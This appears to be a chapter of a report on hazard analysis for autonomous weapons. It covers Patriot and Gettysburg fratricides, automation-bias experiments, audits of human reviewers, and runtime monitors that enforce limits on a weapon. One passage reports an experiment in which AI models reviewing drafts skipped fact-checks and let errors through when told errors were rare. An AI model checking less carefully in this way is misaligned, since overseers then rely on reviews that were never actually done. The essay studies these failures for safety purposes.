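On 22 March 2003 a Patriot crew in Kuwait destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that programmers had based the criteria for this classification on many such missiles from around the world. The criteria were so broad that a Tornado starting its descent could match them. The board of inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

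Several other safeguards were missing or had failed:

- The Tornado's transponder did not answer, probably because its power supply had failed, and the cockpit may have shown no warning.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. (If the transponder had no power, these codes might not have helped.)
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

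The crew were also monitoring up to 50 tracks, according to FlightGlobal. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But they had been trained to fire early and trust the system.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that U.S. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed the rules among the contributory factors. The British finding is more useful for a hazard analysis, because repairing the transponder would still leave the next aircraft that failed to transmit its identity at risk.

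### The Navy F/A-18

Eleven days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Two accounts of the accident attribute it to failures in different functions.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes a Central Command summary of how U.S. missiles shot down a Navy jet. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which recorded its path as a missile track. A second battery then made the same mistake. Each report made the operators more confident in the other reports, and the command centre ordered two launches. The summary does not explain how a jet came to look like a much faster missile.

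John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who worked on the Army's postwar review of Patriot crews, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that radar interference had created a false missile track. Since the Tornado accident, batteries had kept their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before firing. The command centre's officer in charge ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F/A-18.

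The accounts agree that there was no Iraqi missile but differ on whether the command centre meant to launch. If it did, the main failure was identification, but if it did not, mode selection failed as well. Hawley knew the system well and his account explains more, but he published it 14 years after the event, as a personal history. An analyst should take it seriously but not treat it as the official finding.

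As Hawley describes it, the accident closely resembles the Lapwing accident in which an operator lifts a hold and the software resumes firing. The standby rule was a sensible safeguard, but it also made a routine order act as a command to fire. An STPA could have caught this if someone had repeated the analysis after the rule changed.

### What the Army knew beforehand

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of operational tests before the accidents had shown the Patriot system could misclassify what it tracked. The Army had identified this critical function, but developers did not fully fix the problem, and the crews' training and procedures did not cover it.

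Hawley blames the crews less than the people who shaped their jobs. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 encouraged the Army to trust the automation. Training then concentrated on routine drills, and personnel policies put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's review, described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

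The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, also found that Patriot suited the war poorly. Its largely automatic operation would have made sense in a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq it faced nine ballistic missiles among about 41,000 coalition flights. US crews carried out only 11 engagements, and two of them (18%) brought down friendly aircraft. The error rate sounds very low when measured against all coalition flights, at about one for every 20,000. The rocket-launcher example showed the same effect.

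The Army later changed Patriot's chain of command to add oversight and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Yet Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. He argued that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. This is another reason not to lower a rating just because the system has an approval button.

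### USS Gettysburg

These problems recurred in December 2024. During an attack by Houthi forces from Yemen, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy Super Hornets as they prepared to land on a carrier in the Red Sea. One missile hit the first jet after its crew had ejected, and the other passed just behind the second jet.

The Navy released its investigation a year later. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that observers on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. Link 16, the data network that shares the positions of ships and aircraft, had been down for about three hours that evening. The equipment that identifies friendly aircraft had also failed repeatedly, and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the crew members on duty did not know it was broken. They therefore could not tell whether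 a blank reply was some evidence that an aircraft was not friendly or only a result of the fault.

Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The ship had fired both missiles within about a minute, but the battle watch captain did not order a halt until almost five minutes after the first report. Calling off an attack was therefore also a critical function, and it took far too long.

Investigators held the ship's captain responsible and called the decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent". They also found that action at several other levels could have prevented it. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) mentions poor joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion, but not the faulty equipment, so someone who read only the summary would get a misleading list of causes. TWZ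 quotes a Navy officer who said software problems with identification affected ships "across the board", and another who said the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the accident.

ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that brittleness (failure in unfamiliar conditions) and opacity are design problems, not operator problems, because the conditions for good oversight are largely fixed once a system enters service. The missing altitude display on the Vincennes fits this argument well. The Gettysburg case fits only in part, because the ship had spent just seven of the previous 45 days operating with its carrier group, and better software would not have given the crews more practice together.

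### Target lists in Gaza

The evidence about AI-generated target lists is much weaker, because it comes mainly from unnamed sources rather than published inquiries. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a machine-learning system called Lavender that had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The sources said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man, and that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

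The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The two sides disagree about both which function the software performed and how carefully people checked it. Records of what each analyst saw and did could help settle this, but Israel has not published them.

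If the officers' account is right, an officer spending 20 seconds on each name could approve 180 in an hour, and about 18 of them would be wrong. Checking that the target was a man would catch very few of those 18 if most of the people wrongly listed were also men. To catch the others, the officer would need independent evidence about the person, such as the source of the original suspicion, as well as more time. Analysts studying interdependence should therefore establish which errors a check can detect before they consider how long it takes.

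### One error repeated many times

Scharre (2016) argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that a failure in an autonomous weapon can do far more damage than the same failure in a weapon that needs approval for each attack. The damage depends on the task, the surroundings and the time before a person can correct the fault. In the worst case, the weapon keeps attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. Other weapons of the same type may have the same fault.

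Suppose the Lapwing, in automatic mode, starts labelling friendly aircraft as hostile and launches an interceptor every ten seconds. If the operator takes two minutes to stop it, the battery has time for 12 launches, so it fires all eight of its loaded interceptors. A battery that needed approval for each launch might fire once before its operator noticed the mistake.

A common reply is that people misidentify targets too, and Scharre accepts this. The Vincennes is a strong example, because its crew was wrong even though its sensors were right. A machine might also make fewer new errors. If the Lapwing's software made new errors one-tenth as often as a human crew but made each one eight times, it would cause 80% as many wrongful attacks on average, assuming the crew never repeated an error. Giving the same software to 20 batteries would not change the average per battery, but all 20 might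 fail on the same day. Scharre is particularly worried about such mass failures.

Human approval is also a less reliable safeguard than the argument suggests. The Gettysburg's crew fired at a second friendly jet before they understood what they had done to the first, and they had targeted a third. Approval limits repeated mistakes only if people learn the result of one attack before they authorise the next. Human errors can also spread between units, as when two Patriot batteries and a command centre reinforced one another's mistake.

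*Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, is more pessimistic. It argues that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and leave little slack, and that pairing people with machines is not enough to prevent them. Automation can leave operators struggling to understand what a system is doing just when they have to step in. This is a good reason to limit the damage from each failure. But a commander who knows only that accidents are inevitable cannot tell whether to expect one every month or every 50 years, and so cannot tell which design is safer.

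### Which functions recur

Identification failed in all four air-defence cases, and so did communication between units, though in different ways. The captain of the Sides kept a correct assessment to himself, the unit that shot down the Tornado lacked a data link, and the Gettysburg's network was unreliable. In the F/A-18 case, the links worked but spread an error. Better connections would help only if operators could tell whether two reports came from independent evidence. Mode selection was a factor in one case, and only according to Hawley.

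Most of these failures are within reach of the methods already described, provided that the analyst includes the right details:

| Failure | Method that could flag it | Detail the analyst would need to include |
|---|---|---|
| The Vincennes crew believed a climbing aircraft was descending | Interdependence analysis | How each person would know the direction |
| A track number moved to another aircraft | STPA | Track numbers as part of the feedback to the captain |
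| Patriot's criteria matched a Tornado | Functional hazard analysis | The flight paths of friendly aircraft |
| The Tornado's transponder and the battery's data link were both missing | Broken links | The loss of several links together |
| "Ready" caused a launch | STPA | The new standby rule |
| The Gettysburg crew did not know that identification equipment had failed | Interdependence analysis | How the crew would learn of the failure |

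Such a table is easy to fill in after the accident. An analyst who removed one link at a time might well have missed the combination that killed the Tornado's crew. A fairer test would give analysts the design and procedures from before an accident, without telling them what happened, and record whether they found the real problem and how many false alarms they raised.

The cases also cannot show how often each function fails. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified, and its public summary says the data were often too limited to establish exact causes. The Navy blacked out many of the conclusions about the Gettysburg. Inquiries concentrate on accidents, so they reveal little about the occasions when a crew caught the same error in time.

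Who the victims were also distorts the record. These inquiries followed the deaths or near-deaths of a navy's own pilots, an ally's airmen and a planeload of passengers. If a Sandpiper killed a farmer on a tractor in territory its owners did not control, investigators might have no wreckage to examine and no witness to interview, and the army might record the strike as a destroyed howitzer.

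## Giving a human the decision, and testing whether the human can make it

The crew that shot down the Tornado and the crew of the Gettysburg both had authority over their weapons, and both fired at friendly aircraft. A team that puts a person in charge of a critical function therefore has to choose a form of control that suits the function, and then test whether the person can exercise it.

### Forms of control and what they demand

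A person can choose the target, approve one that the machine proposes, veto an attack that will otherwise go ahead, or set the task in advance. For the Sandpiper, each form makes different demands:

| Form | Time | Information | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose | Enough to compare several objects | A view of all the objects, including those the software ranked low | Freedom to pick none of them |
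| Approve | Enough to check one target | Evidence about the target and the people near it | Freedom to refuse without penalty |
| Veto | Enough to notice the attack, judge it and cancel it before the countdown ends | A clear warning, plus everything an approver needs | A working radio link and permission to cancel alone |
| Set the task | Hours before launch, none afterwards | A forecast of who and what will be in the search box during the whole flight | Power to set the area, target and time limit, or to refuse the mission |

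A person's role can shift from choosing to approving without anyone deciding that it should. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain use a ten-level scale on which a computer may offer every option, narrow them to a few, suggest one, or carry out its suggestion if a person agrees. If the Sandpiper finds thirty vehicles and shows the crew only three, its software has already made most of the choice.

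A veto is harder to exercise than approval because the person must also notice in time that an attack is coming. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* says that a supervisor with a veto needs awareness of the situation, enough time, and a means of intervening. It adds that this kind of supervision is "not a panacea", partly because operators may trust the machine too much.

Anyone planning a human check can first test whether the reviewers have enough hours. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), on the review of AI output in fields where errors are costly, gives the condition as

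V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of items to review, L is the time a proper review takes, and C is the time the reviewers have. Suppose the headquarters program that looks for areas free of civilians proposes 300 areas a day, and a proper check takes 12 minutes. That makes 60 hours of work. Four reviewers with six usable hours each have 24. They can check 120 areas properly or give all 300 less than five minutes each, and an office can slip into the second arrangement without anyone ordering it.

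Faster software makes the condition harder to meet. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* describes a trial in which two suppliers' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. No commander could read them all, so in practice the software's ranking would determine which ones the commander saw.

### Whether a human lowers a function's criticality

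A function remains critical when a human reviews its output, but the risk may fall, depending on how many errors the reviewer catches. Of 100 wrong nominations, a reviewer who catches 90% lets 10 through, and one who catches 30% lets 70 through. The software control category is the same for both reviewers, so either could help lower the image model's rating. The review also becomes a critical function and needs its own entry in the hazard analysis.

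The weaker reviewer also makes the model look better. The first reviewer reports 90 errors and the second reports 30, so an office that judges the model by reported errors could conclude that the second crew has the more accurate model.

Both catch rates assume that the mistake is visible. Often the reviewer sees only the picture that misled the machine. A tractor towing a long pipe under a tarpaulin may look like a howitzer to anyone who sees it from above. Let s be the share of wrong nominations in which the picture itself is misleading, and c the share of the remaining errors that the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches none of the misleading ones, the share of errors that gets through is

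s + (1 − s)(1 − c)

If s = 0.6, a reviewer who catches nine out of ten visible mistakes (c = 0.9) still passes 64 of the 100 errors, almost as many as the weak reviewer above. Catching every visible mistake would only reduce this to 60. A second source, such as another drone's view from the side, can do more because it reduces s. If it exposed half of the misleading cases, s would fall to 0.3, and a reviewer with c = 0.9 would pass 37 errors.

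The errors that reach a reviewer are also harder than average to catch, because the tractors the model nominates are the ones that look most like howitzers. A reviewer who scores 90% on an ordinary set of tractor pictures will probably do worse on these.

People can also learn a machine's mistakes. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes an experiment in which participants who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after they lost access to it. A crew that learned what a howitzer looks like from the Sandpiper's model might make the same mistakes as the model, even when looking at a different picture.

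A reviewer can also do harm by rejecting correct nominations. Suppose the Lapwing's software labels 100 tracks hostile, of which 90 are missiles and 10 are friendly aircraft. A reviewer who rejects 30% of the wrong labels and 10% of the right ones prevents three wrongful launches but lets nine missiles through. With the Sandpiper, a mistaken refusal usually means only a missed opportunity, so the case for human approval is much stronger.

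### Experiments on following the machine's advice

Researchers have found two opposite errors in how people respond to a machine's advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept the machine's output without enough checking, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject it even when people should accept it.

#### Spotting enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, each participant did ten real ones, with seven or ten seconds to view an aircraft whose features were partly or entirely hidden. In most rounds, participants answered, received a recommendation and could then change their answer. They were told that the recommendation came from either an AI or a human analyst, which had either undergone "extensive testing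 and training" or was still being tested. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI. But they counted every change, including those from a wrong answer to a right one, so these percentages measure how much people relied on the advice, not how often it misled them.

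Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3% of the time and the earlier participants 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as sex and practice scores. The unadjusted figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are lower, apparently because the totals include rounds in which the advice was right.

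They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that aversion was far more common than bias. This is doubtful. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so there should be about 524 rounds with AI advice *of any kind*. The total in their table is 516, nearly as many. The "rejections" therefore probably include many rounds in which the cadet's first answer was already right.

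The lower rate of automation bias among cadets is more convincing, although training may not be the cause. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets took it in 2025. The cadets were also better at the task from the start, scoring 77% in practice against the public's 52%. The test also could not measure errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. A Lapwing operator would make such an error by ignoring a missile that the software had labelled friendly.

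#### Shooting or holding fire

Civilians performed much worse in simulated drone strikes. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, each marked with a symbol for enemy or ally. They then showed one picture again without its symbol, and the participant had to recall whether it had been marked as enemy or ally. A robot randomly agreed or disagreed with the participant, who then answered again before deciding whether to fire.

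The robot told participants that it could make mistakes. When it disagreed with them, they still reversed their identification 58% of the time in a laboratory experiment with 135 people and 67% of the time in an online experiment with 423. In the online experiment, participants' accuracy fell from 65% to 41% when the robot disagreed, which is worse than chance.

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 Australian officer cadets control a simulated remote gun while watching clips of about 20 seconds, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* A stranger appeared, carrying a weapon in some clips and a phone or camera in others. Some clips had labels like those of image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels had no detectable effect on whether the cadets made the right decision, though a study of this size could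 have missed a small effect. Dobos and colleagues think the cadets were confident enough in what they saw not to rely on the labels.

People may rely on a machine mainly when they cannot check it, which would help reconcile these results. The Australian cadets could look for the weapon, and the West Point cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide. Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a picture shown for less than a second, and those who kept their answers had been more confident in them from the start. The comparison is loose because the groups and tasks differed. Holbrook and colleagues also counted only cases in which the machine disagreed with the participant, whereas the West Point rate covers all wrong advice, including cases in which the cadet had already made the same mistake.

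#### A replica of a real targeting system

The largest military experiment, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, points towards aversion to using algorithms. According to its abstract, quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), researchers rebuilt a decision-support system used in real targeting and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike risked heavy civilian harm. Explaining the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion.

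This seems to conflict with the reports of 20-second reviews in Gaza, though Kahn and colleagues think those reports are probably incorrect. The personnel may have behaved differently because researchers were watching, as one of Schneier's readers suggested. An experiment also lacks a long queue of targets and a commander demanding more strikes. The finding is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically trust AI, but it cannot show what a tired reviewer does near the end of a shift.

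#### Advice about whose lives to risk

Some decisions have no correct answer to check against. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (*Robots in the moral loop*, 2025) had 62 US cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then asked them to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, even at the expense of civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human changed their answers. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed their answers again.

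No group answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers just because someone asked them again. Still, the machine had about as much influence as the person. If software recommends how many civilian deaths to accept in a strike, an officer's approval may reflect the latest recommendation more than a settled judgement.

#### Redirecting missiles in flight

Cummings and Guerlain ran their experiment while helping to design the controls for a new Tomahawk, a cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight. The Navy expected to launch up to 128 in one strike. Sixty-four students used a printed table of missiles and targets to decide which missile to send to a new target. Each did this once with the computer's ranking of the missiles and once without. Half of the students also received intelligence that was not used in the ranking and that made its top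 choice wrong.

The ranking made the students faster but not more accurate overall. They made significantly more mistakes when the ranking was wrong than when it was right. The designers therefore let the computer list the missiles that could reach the target but removed the ranking, so that the operator had to choose. The test used students and paper, so its results are weak evidence about naval crews. Dividing the function was still sensible, because checking fuel and range for 128 missiles is tedious work that follows fixed rules, while choosing among the candidates may depend on information the computer doesn't have.

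Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the best of several AI tools drew up tactical plans faster than military professionals and with fewer errors. If a machine makes fewer mistakes than its reviewer, frequent overrides can make the results worse. The reviewer is then most useful for catching errors that the machine lacks the data to detect, which is another reason to give the reviewer a separate source of information.

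### What an interface can do

The interface is the screen and controls through which a person supervises the weapon. In *Human-Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Puscas (2022) accepts that interfaces let operators monitor a system and take back control, but warns that their success also depends on training, the surroundings and the difficulties posed by AI systems that learn.

**Confidence displays** show the reviewer how far to trust an output. The West Point cadets responded to this kind of information, changing their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6% when it had not. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. But the tested adviser was right no more often than the untested one in the experiment, so the cadets were responding to a label unrelated to accuracy. A real display could mislead a crew in the same way if it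 showed a score from desert trials while the Sandpiper was flying over farmland. Confidence displays also cannot reveal errors that the model makes with high confidence.

Explanations made the Israeli personnel less averse to the AI, but greater acceptance helps only when the AI's recommendation is sound. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested screens for checking the work of AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps. With a new design that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. A weapon designer who measured only speed and user satisfaction would miss that lack of improvement in accuracy.

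**Forced comparison** makes the reviewer think before agreeing. The crew might have to record its own identification before seeing the machine's, or compare the howitzer label with the next most likely one. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of thought before the advice appears, and cite a study in which such measures reduced overtrust in a meal-planning task. But their participants had all given an answer before the robot spoke, and most still reversed it when the robot disagreed. This suggests that committing to an answer first may not help much if the person has little evidence for it.

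Independent evidence addresses the problem more directly, but only if the reviewer uses it. The Tomahawk students had intelligence that contradicted the computer's ranking, and some followed the ranking anyway. A better screen might have shown the conflict beside the recommendation and required the students to respond to it.

Designers can also show evidence without recommending an action. Cummings and Guerlain describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Correct advice helped the pilots, but those given wrong advice did worse than those with no aid. Sarter and Schroeder therefore preferred displays of the aircraft's condition to displays of recommended actions, unless the advice is perfectly reliable, which no learned function is.

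Experienced operators still need well-designed interfaces. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes from an aviation case study that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. It recommends consistent design, particularly for systems that will receive upgrades. For example, if a software update moved the Lapwing's mode indicator, its most practised operators might be the most likely to look in the wrong place.

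### How to audit human control

An armed force can use its own records to check whether reviewers are exercising control. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns AI in software development, proposes several measures that would also suit a weapon:

| Measure | Compare it with | Warning sign | What could mislead the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | The time a competent reviewer needs | Most decisions take far less | Some cases really are easy |
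| Override rate | The machine's measured error rate | Reviewers reject fewer items than the machine gets wrong | Reviewers may be rejecting the wrong items |
| Detection of planted errors | The catch rate that the safety case assumes | The rate is low or falling | The planted errors may be too obvious |
| Workload | The queue, hours on duty and other tasks | Reviews get shorter as the queue grows | Records may omit informal work |
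| Acceptance patterns | Other reviewers, other hours and other kinds of target | One reviewer accepts everything, or acceptance rises late in a shift | That reviewer may have had an unusually good batch |
| Time to stop an attack | The time before harm occurs | Crews stop too late in drills | Crews may know that a drill is coming |

Override and error rates are more useful together than apart. Reviewers cannot have caught more wrong nominations than they rejected in total, so

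catch rate ≤ override rate / error rate

If the Sandpiper's model is wrong in 10% of its nominations and crews reject 2% of them, the crews catch at most 20% of the errors. The auditor needs an error rate from a separate team that checks a sample of nominations against better evidence, because the crews' reports omit the errors they missed.

A long run of acceptances can also be a sign that a reviewer is missing errors. A reviewer who catches 90% of that model's errors should reject at least 9% of its nominations. If errors occur independently, the chance that such a reviewer accepts 50 in a row is 0.91⁵⁰, or about 0.9%. A large force will produce a few such runs by chance, so a single run is a reason to look at the reviewer's records but doesn't prove carelessness.

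Planting errors measures the catch rate directly, but a small test gives only a rough estimate. If a crew catches 15 of 50 planted errors, the observed rate is 30%, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 19% to 44%. Reviewers would have to catch about 30 planted errors without missing any to support a claim that they miss fewer than one in ten.

The planted errors must also resemble real ones. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on whether AI saves its users time, warns that planted errors can make detection look better than it is. People also tend to miss things more often when they are rare, so a test in which a third of the nominations are wrong may overstate how well a crew detects errors when only one nomination in a hundred is wrong. The system must never be able to attack a planted target, so these tests should take place in a simulator or behind a lock that blocks the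 attack even if the crew misses the error.

Auditors should ask how accurate reviewers believe the machine is. *Counting the Bandages* describes an experiment in which the reviewers were apparently AI models checking drafts. When they were told that 3% of drafts contained errors, but the real figure was 30%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of cases. When they were told the true rate, they looked something up in every review and let no wrong figures through. Human crews may react differently, but a commander who exaggerates a model's accuracy gives them a reason to check less. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Planted errors may therefore help keep reviewers alert as well as test them.

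An operator's workload includes tasks unrelated to the target. In research on Tomahawk supervision, Cummings found that operators needed help managing instant messages, which competed with the missiles for their attention. An auditor who timed only the approval screen would miss this extra work.

### The dispute over "meaningful human control"

Audits can show what a reviewer does, but not how much human control a weapon should be under. Much of the debate about this concerns "meaningful human control", a phrase from the campaign group Article 36.

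Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) define the phrase by three conditions. The human must act as a fail-safe who stops a malfunction from becoming an unlawful attack, must be someone others can hold accountable, and must exercise moral agency, so that a person rather than a machine decides to take a life.

Critics object that "meaningful human control" is too vague to apply. *Filling the Empty Box*, a paper by Amoroso and Tamburrini published by the European Society of International Law, responds by proposing "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes the mission, the place and the way the weapon works, and the "then" part states the form of human control that the law would require. For example, the rules might require a human to approve every attack if a weapon hunts vehicles among farms, but require only that a human can veto attacks if it intercepts missiles over open sea.

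This answers much of the objection, but "approval" would still cover both a reviewer who catches 90% of errors and one who catches 30%. A rule could also require a minimum review time or catch rate. States would then have to argue openly about the number, and an inspector could check compliance with the one they agreed on.

Others object that the idea demands too much. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that decisions made before launch cannot replace control during use, and that autonomous systems may have to operate at human speed. By that standard, the Sandpiper without a radio link is unacceptable no matter how small its search box is. Wood, who compares a weapon to a thermostat that carries out its owner's wishes, would disagree. The Lapwing is a harder case, because operating at human speed during a heavy attack would let some missiles hit the base.

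People disagree partly because the three conditions have different purposes. The fail-safe condition concerns results, so experiments and audits can test it, and a good enough automatic safeguard might meet it better than a tired operator. The moral condition does not depend on results, so someone who believes that only a person may decide to kill will want a person to decide even if a machine would make fewer mistakes, and catch rates cannot settle that disagreement.

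## Setting limits the machine cannot exceed

An automatic limit can stop a wrongful attack even when the operator is tired, misled or out of radio contact. Designers can restrict where a weapon goes, how long it operates, what it attacks and how often. They can also keep its warhead locked until certain conditions hold. Each limit guards against only some failures.

### Eight limits and how they fail

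Most of these examples use the Sandpiper drone. The limit on engagements uses the Lapwing air-defence battery, because a Sandpiper can only explode once.

| Limit | Failure it contains | How the limit can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Area: the drone may attack only inside its search box | It drifts over a town and attacks there | False satellite signals make it calculate that it is still inside the box |
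| Duration: the search ends after 20 minutes | Families move into the box an hour after the crew checked it | The families arrive after five minutes, or a power cut resets the clock |
| Target type: howitzers only | The drone attacks a bus that it has recognised as a bus | The model labels a tractor as a howitzer |
| Number of engagements: the battery may launch two interceptors before the operator renews its permission | A labelling fault leads to eight launches | Both launches hit friendly aircraft, or a real attack uses up the allowance |
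| No learning in the field | The software adopts behaviour that nobody has tested | Someone loads an unchecked update between flights |
| Arming interlock: the fuze stays locked until its own sensors register launch and flight | A stray command unlocks the fuze on the launch rail | A fault in the fuze's controller unlocks it anyway |
| Deactivation: the crew can call off the dive and relock the fuze | The crew sees a child near the target after approving the attack | The radio fails, or the order arrives too late |
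| Self-neutralisation: the drone destroys or disables an unused warhead without waiting for an order | A child finds a live warhead a week later | The mechanism fails, or it sets off the warhead beside someone |

A limit is less reliable when it shares parts with the function it restrains. If the Sandpiper's area limit and its navigation software use the same satellite receiver, a single jammer can mislead both. A second position estimate, based on gyroscope and airspeed readings, would at least reveal a sudden disagreement with the receiver. The Department of Defense advises designers of unmanned systems to minimise such common causes of failure where the risk is serious or high.

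It also advises that autonomous functions should attack only targets that an authorised human has defined beforehand. But if a Sandpiper's image model misclassifies a tractor as one of those targets, the weapon can kill the farmer on it without its software detecting a breach of the rule. The limit on target type depends on the same image model whose mistakes it is supposed to contain, so it gives much less protection than the limits on area and time.

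Without the ban on learning, a machine could change its own decision rules. Earlier tests would then no longer apply to it, and two drones of the same type might start to behave differently. The Department of Defense wants operators to be able to switch learning off, but it does not rule out learning during a mission if the benefit outweighs the risk. A stricter design would store the Sandpiper's model in memory that the drone cannot rewrite, and check before launch that it matches the approved version. The drone could still record sensor data so that engineers could train and test a new model later.

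Self-neutralisation works best with two mechanisms that fail for different reasons. Suppose the small charge meant to destroy an unexploded Sandpiper fails 5% of the time. The fuze needs battery power to fire, and the battery drains within a day in 99% of drones. If the two failures are independent, 5 in 10,000 unexploded Sandpipers (0.05 × 0.01) could still detonate by fuze after a day. The explosive remains in every warhead that the charge failed to destroy, so even a drone with a dead battery could kill someone who cuts it open for scrap.

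Space launches raise a similar problem because autonomous flight termination systems destroy a rocket that strays off course, without waiting for a person on the ground. In *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis of space launch vehicles*, Rising and Leveson (2018) argue that the growing use of these systems makes it more important to analyse software for hazards, because engineers usually leave software out of fault trees. An analyst studying a self-destruct function has to consider that the software might not send the command when it is needed, or might send it while the vehicle is on course.

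### How a runtime monitor enforces a limit

Engineers can enforce many of these limits through runtime assurance. A complex controller, which may contain learned functions, flies the weapon, and a much simpler runtime monitor checks what the controller is about to do. If the next action could break a limit, the monitor blocks it or hands control to a fallback, a basic program with one job, such as turning back.

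This works even if nobody understands the complex controller. Engineers verify the monitor and the fallback, which are small enough for the code checks that reviewers could not carry out on the image model. The Department of Defense cites ASTM F3269-17, a standard for unmanned aircraft that describes this arrangement.

The department also coined the term "deterministic checkpoint" for a point at which an operator or a program reviews the planned behaviour and can step in. "Deterministic" normally means that the same input always produces the same output. A well-written monitoring program behaves this way but a tired operator is unlikely to, so an analyst should record which one does the checking.

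#### The condition for a guarantee

A monitor can guarantee safety only if it acts while the fallback can still reach a safe state. Let R be the set of situations from which the fallback can keep the drone safe. If the drone starts in R, and the monitor always switches to the fallback before the drone can leave R, the drone stays safe whatever the complex controller does.

For an area limit, the monitor therefore has to act well before the drone reaches the edge. Suppose the Sandpiper flies straight at the edge in still air. It needs a margin of at least

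v(t₁ + t₂) + r + e

where v is its speed, t₁ the time between checks, t₂ the delay before it starts to turn, r its turning radius and e the largest error in its position. At 30 metres a second, with half a second each for t₁ and t₂, a turning radius of 100 metres and a position error of 20 metres, the margin is 150 metres. In a box one kilometre square, the drone could then search freely only in the central 700 metres by 700 metres, or 49% of the area.

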